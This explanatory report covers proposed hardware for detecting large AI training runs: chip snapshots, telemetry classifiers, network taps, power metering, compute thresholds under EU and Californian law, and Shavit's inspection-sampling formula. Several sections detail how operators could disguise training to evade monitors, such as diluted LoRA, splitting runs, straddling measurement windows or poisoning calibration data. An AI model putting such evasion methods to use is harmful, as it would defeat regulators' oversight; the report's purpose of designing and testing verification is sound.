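# Hardware devices for detecting very large AI training runs: designs, limits and political acceptability

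## What is inside an AI data centre, and why monitor it for training?

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised processors, known as AI chips or accelerators, that developers use to create, or train, AI models and to run them. Training the largest models takes many thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. Since about 2020 researchers have proposed hardware that would reveal this training to an outside party, such as extra logic inside the chips, boxes on the network cables and sensors on the power supply. A regulator or a foreign government could use it to check what a developer reports about its training. Researchers have taken measurements on real chips and built a few small prototypes, but most of the designs are still proposals and almost none of the hardware exists in finished form.

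### Training and inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. It proceeds in steps, each with the same four parts.

In the forward pass, the chips put a batch of example text through the model, which produces a prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word). A formula, the loss, turns the errors into a single number. In the backward pass, the chips work back from the loss through the model's layers and compute, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Those values make up the gradient. One copy of the model would take far too long to get through the data, so developers run many copies at once on different examples, and each copy arrives at a gradient of its own. The copies then exchange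 and average their gradients so that all of them make the same correction, which is gradient synchronisation. Last comes the weight update. In its simplest form, with K copies, gradients g₁ to g_K and a small step size η, it is

w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

after which the next batch begins. A large run, as Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes it, repeats this thousands or millions of times.

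The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures the speed of a chip. For a standard model, the forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice that. The total is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP.

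Inference means running the finished model. It needs only the forward pass, so the weights stay fixed and there is no gradient to compute. Two copies that serve different users therefore have nothing to exchange. A big model may still need several chips to hold it, and those chips need fast links among themselves, but the traffic between groups of chips can be light. Shavit points out that inference needs far less communication between chips than training does, and several of the proposed devices depend on that difference.

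### From the chip to the edge of the building

The smallest unit is the chip with its high-bandwidth memory, which is mounted in stacks beside the processor and holds a share of the weights and gradients during training. Most AI chips can do both training and inference, though makers have started to separate the two. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Oracle Integrates NVIDIA and Google AI Accelerators*, Google's eighth-generation chips come in one version mainly for large-scale training, the TPU 8t, and another for inference, the TPU 8i. The chip is the first place a monitoring device could go. The device could be firmware (the low-level software built into the chip) that keeps a log, a counter in the silicon, or a separate secure processor in the same sealed enclosure, which the literature calls a guarantee processor. It could also be a current sensor on the chip's power supply, which would work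 without reading the data.

Several chips, often eight, share a server with ordinary processors and network cards, and a stack of servers fills a rack. Chips within a server or rack communicate over the shortest and fastest links in the building, which let them work almost as one processor. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain. Its links are mostly copper, which suits distances below about three to five metres. Traffic on a link can be monitored with a tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic while letting it pass. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that copper is awkward to tap because the device has to read the electrical signal and send it on again, which either adds delay or requires switch makers to change the chips in their switches.

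Racks are grouped into pods, or "scalable units", and network switches join the pods into a cluster. The links at these levels are optical fibre. A simple splitter can divert part of the light in a fibre to a second receiver, so a tap need not interrupt the link as long as enough light still reaches the original receiver. A tap captures only the traffic on the links it covers, so tapping every link between racks captures all the traffic that leaves a rack but none that stays inside one.

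Cankaya distinguishes three networks that run through these levels. The compute fabric carries data between AI chips, including gradients. The storage fabric carries training data in and saved copies of the model out. An ordinary Ethernet network carries instructions, users' prompts and the model's answers. Some operators keep the three physically separate, while others merge two of them. IEEE ComSoc's *Inside Amazon's new data center network architecture* (2026) reports that Amazon has been installing a flatter, "quasi-random" network instead of the usual tree of switches. Because layouts vary, a verifier would have to work out for each site which cables a hidden job could use.

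Monitoring is simpler at the edge of the building, where traffic between the data centre and the outside world ("north-south" traffic) passes through a small number of fibres. A device on those fibres would catch all of this traffic as long as the site has no other connection. It would miss "east-west" traffic, which passes between machines inside the building and is the only traffic that carries gradients when a training run fits in one building. The final option is to put a sensor on the facility's power feed.

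### Why rules attach to training compute

The data, algorithms and finished weights of AI models are all easy to copy and hard to count, though lawmakers could in principle regulate any of them to single out the most capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the case for regulating computation, or "compute", instead: large runs are detectable because they need physical infrastructure and a great deal of power; advanced chips are excludable, meaning that export controls and licences can restrict access to them; and computation is quantifiable in floating-point operations (FLOP).

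Shavit adds that the training run is the last point at which the activity to be monitored is large and confined to a few organisations. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone who holds the weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, and policing this would mean watching what private individuals do with their own computers.

However, compute is only a proxy for what lawmakers care about. Shavit concedes that there is no easily observable difference between a training run for social benefit and one for criminal misuse, because both use the same hardware. Regulators can therefore use a run's size to decide whether to investigate it, but can infer little from size about what they will find. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the European Commission also accepts this weakness, describing training compute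 as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though the best one for now.

### The thresholds in force

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which extra duties apply to a training run or the resulting model. The two best known are in European and Californian law.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The threshold remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an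 update, with tens of models about to pass the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Amendments that took effect in July gave companies more time to meet other duties but, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, did not defer those on general-purpose models.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications.

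An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for about a month. California's figure would take 100,000 chips about a month.

Both laws rely on developers to calculate their own training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider can estimate its compute either by tracking chip use or by calculating from the model's architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* puts the permitted error at 30%, so a provider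 could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used just over 10^25. In California, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

Enforcement has become tougher without closing this gap. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also designate a model that it was not notified about, if it learns that the model exists. But the Commission has no tool of its own for detecting a training run that a developer did not disclose.

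The United States briefly required reports on large computing clusters as well as large training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the threshold for clusters at more than 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari concludes from the order that governments can administer such reporting, but finds that the EU, the US and the UK have not set up any independent technical means of checking the figures they receive.

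### Provers and verifiers

Research on such checks borrows two terms from cryptography. The prover operates the chips and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", one that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Even an honest prover will refuse a device that leaks its weights, data or methods.

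Shavit considers both domestic and international oversight. In domestic oversight, a state checks companies on its own territory and can demand records under threat of civil or criminal penalties. In international oversight, states check each other, and a government that wants to cheat can use its hackers and its control over the site. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent. Under them, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty about American ones.

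A method that works for a cloud company monitoring its customers can fail between states. For example, a cloud company could spot a large run just by seeing that one customer has rented thousands of chips for many days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives this method a low feasibility rating between states, because a state is in effect a single customer that can split a big job into many small, innocent-looking ones.

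*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that a verifier in either setting must confirm that chips are used as declared and within the rules, and must also rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. A device on a chip or a cable can help at known sites. To find undisclosed data centres, the verifier needs other means, such as whistleblowers, intelligence services or records of where the chips went.

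### How the idea developed

Much of this work starts from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could back up their public claims with evidence. One of its recommendations was that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators, which at the time lacked the protected enclaves that ordinary processors had. Another was that at least one AI laboratory account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project. With reliable figures, an auditor might notice that an organisation had more computing power than its reported project used, and ask where the rest went. The report aimed to help willing companies show that they were honest, and did not call for comprehensive compute reporting to be a universal requirement.

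Shavit's 2023 paper considered the harder case of a prover that cheats with a government's resources. In his design, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which inspectors would compare with the developer's training records. He presented the design as an outline with open problems, and noted that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already shipped, many without the security features it needed.

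That obstacle helps explain the later interest in equipment outside the chip, which operators could add to machines they already own. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification. One uses features built into chips, two use external devices (network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power), and three rely on people. In 2026, Cankaya studied where taps could go and what they might cost, and called for pilot projects. Work on power has moved from calculation towards measurement. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility's electricity draw and finds a regular rise and fall during training that inference lacks, while *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 NVL chip.

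Power readings mostly serve as a cross-check. The designs that measure or limit the computation or its data traffic fall into four families. On-chip records would store fingerprints of a model's weights from random moments in its training for an inspector to examine later. Counters and signed reports would count a chip's operations and report the total with a cryptographic signature, so that the operator could not alter it undetected. Network taps would copy or fingerprint the data on chosen links, and the verifier would compare this with the operator's declared work. Interconnect limits would cap the data rate between groups of chips at a level high enough for inference but too low for large-scale training.

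## What would a device have to detect?

Lawmakers write thresholds in FLOP, but most monitoring devices measure how many chips are busy and for how long, how much data crosses a cable, what a chip holds in memory, or how much current it draws. A designer must therefore convert the threshold into one of these quantities and then find out which harmless activities give the same reading.

### From FLOP to chips and days

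The conversion depends on the chip's top speed and on utilisation, the share of that speed that a real job achieves:

chip-days = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 86,400 seconds)

An H100 running at 40% of its 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

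Some runs are already larger than this. By September 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, had published estimates as high as about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a single run. A run of that size would need 14.5 million chip-days on the same chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW, so the power column below assumes one kilowatt per chip.

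| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-days | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 290,000 | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 14.5 million | 145,000 | 145 MW |

These figures are rough. At 30% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes 3.9 million chip-days instead of 2.9 million. The number format matters even more, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, list the top speed of Nvidia's older A100 chip as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A verifier who knows only how many chips were busy, and for how long, could easily misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two.

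Even so, a chip count is good for ruling out small sites. A site with 1,000 of the chips in the example would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a verifier could ignore it unless it was working with other sites. A count is much worse at proving that training took place, because a popular chatbot can also keep tens of thousands of chips busy for months. Electricity use has the same weakness. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a utility can see a constant 10 MW load but can't tell from its size that the site is an AI data centre, and an operator can hide the load by generating its own power.

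### Traffic between servers

Training and inference differ most sharply in how much data the copies of a model exchange. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (weights). In a 16-bit format each gradient value takes two bytes, so a full set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. Every copy of the model has to both send and receive about that much at each training step. If a step takes ten seconds, that averages about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second in both directions combined, which the paper rounds to 10^11.

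For inference, they consider a group of 72 chips that holds one copy of the model and serves users. Each chip handles at most about 10,000 tokens a second, and a token compresses to about two bytes. The prompts and answers crossing the group's boundary therefore come to

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

or roughly 10^6. Training needs about 100,000 times as much, and they measured a gap of about that size in a small test on four chips.

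The inputs are rough, but even large errors would not close the gap between training and inference. The size of the gradients depends on the number of weights, not on how much text the model processes in a step. A developer can therefore lower the average rate by putting more text into each step, so that steps take longer and exchanges happen less often. Steps of 100 seconds would still leave 10^10 bytes per second, or 10,000 times the inference figure. To close the rest of the gap, the developer would need a different kind of training, such as low-communication methods or reinforcement learning.

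The inference figure could also be too low because it counts only prompts and answers. Some services read prompts on one group of chips and write the answers on another, so they have to pass intermediate results between the two. A verifier who drew the boundary between those groups would see far more traffic than the example suggests.

A device at the edge of the building would miss the gradients of a run that fits inside. It would detect traffic such as dataset downloads and uploads of model copies, which *How to Catch a GPU* describes as modest and intermittent. At two bytes per token, a dataset of 17 trillion tokens is only 34 terabytes. In the DeepSeek example, each copy of the model sends that much gradient data in 25 steps, or about four minutes. The operator can also cut the training network off from the outside entirely.

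### Memory contents

During training, a chip's memory holds the model's weights, their gradients and, usually, running averages that the optimiser (the routine that uses gradients to update the weights) keeps for each weight. During inference, it holds the weights, which don't change, and temporary data for each user's request.

A change in the weights is the most direct evidence of training that a device could collect. Traffic, chip activity and power reveal only the work that normally goes with training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a run that did all the computation of training but threw away every weight update, so the model never learned anything. A monitor on the chip's power cable flagged every stretch of that run as training, just as it did for real training. A device that compared the weights at two moments could have told the two apart.

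Designs that use memory contents record only a hash, a short fingerprint of those contents, to keep the model's weights secret. A device could instead measure how full the memory is, which is less intrusive because it reveals nothing about the model's content. Memory use tends to climb and then level off as a job starts, and the pattern differs between kinds of work. But an operator can disguise the pattern by reserving memory in advance or by training in a way that uses less memory.

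### Chip counters

Nvidia's chips already report their condition through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine readings every second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amounts of data sent and received over the link to the server's main processor. None of these contains weights or training data.

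The study covers 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. Their classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, each fitted to a different sample of the data.

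The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on 30-second stretches from runs left out of the fitting data. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. Rahman and Tajdari also left each of nine GPU models out of the fitting data in turn and tested the classifier on the missing model. Accuracy was 100% for eight models and above 99% for the other. The classifier worked on new hardware because the fitting data covered many kinds of chip. A classifier fitted to a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

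Unfamiliar disguises were harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which one side invented ways to hide training and the other refitted the classifier to catch them. The disguises included slowing the clock, imitating a mining program and mixing each training step with up to twenty times as much inference. A classifier fitted without any disguised examples missed some of these completely. When it was fitted to all but one family of disguises, it caught an average of 95.2% of the training hidden by the family left out.

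That average excludes the final round, in which the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. One trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that neither window was mostly training. Another was to run a copy of the classifier alongside the job and switch to other work whenever the copy indicated likely training. Detection rates for such unfamiliar tricks ranged from 43% to 87%. The rate was lowest for a diluted form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

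Rahman and Tajdari argue that the verifier ultimately has the advantage over the evader, because the backward pass makes training on a given number of tokens use about three times as much energy as running the model on them. This difference helps only a verifier who knows how many tokens the chip processed. An operator can keep its energy use down to the level of inference by training more slowly, on fewer tokens in the same time.

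The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs. On those, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, even when the training was disguised in an unfamiliar way, but this does not show how well it would perform on 29,000 GPUs. The results also assume that the operator cannot alter the readings, which current chips do not guarantee.

### Power draw

A verifier can measure electric current with its own equipment, without relying on the chip's reports. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training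 data.

Much of the signal comes from the chip updating the weights. The forward and backward passes keep the processor busy, but the update spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current. To try to hide this dip, Gargiulo and Kulp split the update into pieces, slowed the chip down, mixed in decoy inference and used a diluted form of LoRA. The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. When tested on a disguise it hadn't been fitted to, a classifier still caught at least 99% of the training for the first three, but only 48–88% for the diluted LoRA. Adding a rule that detects the dip raised the diluted LoRA figure to at least 98%.

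All these classifiers learn what training looks like. The alternative is to learn what the permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed this approach, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests it with 23 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model of 168 million weights. The monitor learned only from idling and declared inference. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip switched between inference and training, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

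Monitoring every chip would require a great many probes, so a meter on the whole building is attractive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes the signal such a meter could pick up. Thousands of chips compute together and then exchange gradients together, and the power they draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, but its frequency drifts as chips slow down or links become congested, so the detection method tracks a slowly changing frequency.

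On simulated power data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. It hid training in up to 73% of windows, but the method still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

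These results come from simulations, and the largest runs may cycle more slowly than the method assumes. It searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The ten-second step in the DeepSeek traffic example falls outside that range, although shorter cycles within the step might still show up. A verifier could also search for slower cycles, but would need longer stretches of data. An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge with each step, so that the building's power draw looks flat. The verifier would then need a meter on the batteries or between them and the chips.

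Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much of it took place. Each operation uses energy, so a total energy reading should put a ceiling on the number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how high that ceiling is when the operator is trying to hide work. They split the energy into three parts:

energy = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead

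The verifier sees only the total energy used. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. If the verifier allows for the high end of that range, an operator can run its declared work at the low end and use the difference for hidden work. Hidden 8-bit operations took as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the machine's capacity. The hidden work runs in the other 58% of the time at twice the speed, which gives 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the machine's full 16-bit capacity. The chip would be doing nearly four times as many operations as the operator declared, and the energy total would still match the declaration. This is an upper bound that assumes every condition favors the operator at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid 0.41 of capacity.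 The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier can gather much more evidence, for example by rerunning the declared work under known conditions. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to check whether a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

### False alarms

Even a small error rate becomes a problem when a device monitors thousands of chips. If Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% error rate applied separately to every 30-second window, a chip running only inference would produce about 88 false flags a day, and 29,000 such chips would produce more than 2.5 million. A sensible design would require several flags in a row before raising an alarm.

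The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* does this, and it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 29,000 chips would still produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Less than half an hour of the test was active inference, so the data cannot rule out six false alarms an hour on a chip that is serving users. Combining readings from many chips should help, since a real run would affect thousands of them at once, but none of these studies tested this on a cluster.

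Scientific computing is more likely than some other legitimate work to cause alarms. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere among many chips, and after each time step the chips exchange data about the edges of their regions, so the simulation alternates between computing and communicating, much as training does. Rahman and Tajdari could mostly tell 65 runs of scientific software from training, but those runs used at most eight chips. For traffic between servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they have not tested weather simulation. A monitor that accepts only declared work will flag any simulation that the operator forgot to declare. In the single-chip test, undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time.

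Large inference jobs can also look like training. Reading a long prompt keeps the processor busy much as a forward pass in training does, whereas writing an answer depends mainly on memory speed. The test on one H200 also included running two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier on new recordings. The version trained on disguised workloads flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The other version flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but completely missed one kind of hidden training. The recordings came from slightly different equipment, which may explain part of the failure, but a verifier would face such differences at every new site.

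*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that, at the building level, false alarms will come from servers that only read prompts and from large batches of inference, such as a developer testing a model on thousands of questions at once. The chips' own power controls can also cause false alarms. On an A100, they produced a slow oscillation whenever the load varied. A verifier could list such harmless rhythms for each site, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match one.

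A monitor that had learned what is normal from one day's recording of declared inference flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days, so inspectors would have to come back several times. They would also have to make sure that the operator was not training during the recording. In one trial, 90 seconds of training in 28 minutes of calibration data made the monitor miss the best-hidden run entirely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong.

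Experiments are a different problem because they are training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that developers use a significant share of their chips for experiments rather than final runs. An experiment on 1,000 chips for ten days uses about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.35% of California's threshold. A classifier that flags this experiment as training is correct, but the developer has broken no rule.

### What counts as one run

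About 290 experiments of that size take as many chip-days as one run of 10^26 FLOP. They might be 290 separate small models or 290 parts of one large model. The law treats these cases very differently because the threshold applies to the total computation used for each model, which in California includes later fine-tuning. A device that measures only whether chips are busy cannot distinguish the two cases.

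An operator can split a run across several buildings or cloud companies, or over time by saving the model, pausing and resuming elsewhere. A verifier who can see all the network links between chips can group those that exchange gradients into one run, because they are working on the same model. Traffic does not connect the parts of a paused run, since a job in March and a job in June exchange nothing directly. A power meter on the building reveals even less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* acknowledges that its method cannot identify which run a rhythm in the power draw belongs to or how large that run is.

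A cloud company can already do some of this grouping by customer account. It also controls the machines, which makes it hard for a customer to tamper with the readings. The main way to evade detection is to split the job among several companies. Those companies could detect this by comparing records, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that this works only if each company can recognise training on its own chips.

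These advantages disappear when a state is the only customer, as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The state could label 29,000 chips as 290 unrelated jobs of 100 chips each, and the verifier would have no ordinary customer accounts to compare them with. The state also controls all the software, so the verifier cannot simply trust the chips' own readings.

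An agreement could make this easier by requiring the operator to declare every job. Any undeclared job would then be grounds for an inquiry, whether or not it turned out to be training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares an alarm about an undeclared job to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but does not by itself prove a violation. The verifier would still have to add up the declared jobs that contributed to the same model. To connect a job in March with one in June, it would need evidence that the second started from the weights the first produced.

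## How could a chip record the training it took part in?

The model weights in a chip's memory could link one job to another, because they depend on every earlier training step. The snapshots in Shavit's 2023 design rely on this. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still found unsolved technical problems in using AI chips' own features for verification.

### Taking a snapshot

During a large run, each chip holds a shard, a piece of the model with millions or billions of weights. In Shavit's design, the firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting the chip at every clock cycle. When it does, the chip freezes briefly and sends a copy of its shard to the server's ordinary processor, which saves it in the operator's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard. It either writes the hash to a permanent memory that no other software can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier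 trusts, which must acknowledge receipt before the chip can resume work. Storing the hash on the chip suits data centres with no outside connection.

The verifier receives only the hash, but the operator cannot later pass off a different shard as the original, because finding another shard with the same hash is practically impossible.

The firmware has to take its snapshots at random times. If it took them at noon each day, the operator could load a harmless model at 11:59 and bring the real one back at 12:01. Keeping the chance of a snapshot the same at every clock cycle also leaves the operator no safe period after one. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has about a 0.4% chance of a snapshot in any given hour, including the hour after the last one.

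A single snapshot can expose a whole run because the copies of the model exchange gradients at every step, so each shard reflects the work of all the chips and all the data since the start. Shavit notes that a shard could take far more than 2^1,000,000 different values, even if each weight were rounded to a single bit. Training will almost never produce a particular value without the right settings, random seed and order of data. To explain one shard, the operator has to account for the whole model up to that moment and the computation that produced it.

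However, a snapshot doesn't show what happened after it was taken. A snapshot from the first week of a 100-day run could also have come from a small, legal run that stopped that week.

Snapshots also slow training, because the other chips in a synchronised run may have to wait for the frozen one. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 29,000 chips would be interrupted about every 30 seconds. If each interruption lasted one second, the run would lose about 3% of its time. Shavit recommends taking snapshots as rarely as reliable detection allows. He also considers having a central server order fewer snapshots, but the operator could swap the weights before passing the order to the chip.

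The operator could avoid this by installing firmware that takes no snapshots. To prevent that, the chip must reject firmware its maker has not signed and block any return to an older version, and the maker must sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. An operator might also delay installing the snapshot firmware until just before an inspection, so the chip would have to report its firmware version in advance.

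### How many chips to inspect

Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat these protections, so Shavit proposes physical inspections as well as remote reports. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. This could happen at the data centre, or the operator could remove the storage from the servers and send the servers to a neutral site. The verifier would choose the chips at random, which would require a register of every chip the operator owns.

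Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips to inspect:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

- s is the number of chips the verifier inspects in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the verifier wants.
- H is the size of run, in FLOP, above which the rule applies.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
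- C is the number of chips the operator owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days.

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a probability of H ÷ (a × T × C) of belonging to it. Inspecting that chip is useful only if it took a snapshot during the run. The probability that it took at least one snapshot in a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × T_m). Multiplying these two probabilities gives q, the probability that a single inspection exposes the run. The probability that every inspection misses the run is (1 − q)^(s × T ÷ T_m), and the formula gives the smallest s that keeps this below 1 − p.

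Because snapshots from the first H FLOP of a run prove nothing, Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H FLOP. A verifier that wants this level of confidence about every run of 10^25 FLOP must set H to 5 × 10^24, which doubles the number of inspections.

One of Shavit's examples is a projected run that he calls Chinchilla-280B. It takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and the operator owns 100,000 H100s. At full speed an H100 performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run would occupy 314 chips for a year, or 0.314% of the total. With f = 0.1 and a monitoring period of 30 days, 95% of those chips would have at least one snapshot by the end of the first period. This gives q = 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.00298. For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier needs

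log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 inspections

over the year, which matches the figure in Shavit's table. That is about 63 chips every 30 days, or 760 in twelve rounds with five days of the year left over.

The same calculation applies to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Epoch AI's highest estimate, hidden among 10 million H100s. The run would occupy about 15,900 chips for a year, or 0.159% of the total, and q would be 0.00151. The verifier would need about 1,530 inspections. That is twice as many as in the first example, because the operator has 100 times as many chips and the run is 50 times larger.

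| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips owned | Chips needed for one year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 100,000 | 10 | 24,300 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 100,000 | 314 | 771 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 10 million | 314 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 10 million | 4,030 | 6,020 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10 million | 15,900 | 1,530 |

The first four rows come from Shavit's table, and the last is calculated with his formula. They show that the method suits very large runs but quickly becomes impractical for smaller ones.

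These figures cautiously assume that the chips run at full speed. At 40% utilisation, a run occupies two and a half times as many chips, so the two worked examples would need only about 310 and 610 inspections. But if switching to 8-bit numbers doubled the speed of training, it would double the number of inspections.

Changing the number of chips does little to help an operator avoid detection. Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to find one of them, but the run then spans more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that the probability of detection falls by less than 5%, even if the run lasts 100 times as long. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

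Several companies could also contribute chips to one run, perhaps under orders from their government. An audit of any one company would then find only a small part of the run. Shavit proposes sampling all the chips in the world as if they had a single owner. He estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

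The comparison assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. It also assumes that an inspector can check about four chips per working day, which Shavit thinks more likely if operators bring the chips to a central site. The estimate leaves out the people who would analyse the developers' records. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of chips and their speed, but falls as the threshold rises. With the same chips, a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would require only about 4,600 inspections a year, enough work for five people.

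### Checking the developer's account

For each hash on an inspected chip, the operator must supply a matching training transcript. The transcript consists of the settings (including the code and random seed), the training data in the order they were used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model that the developer saves at intervals, usually with the optimiser's running averages.

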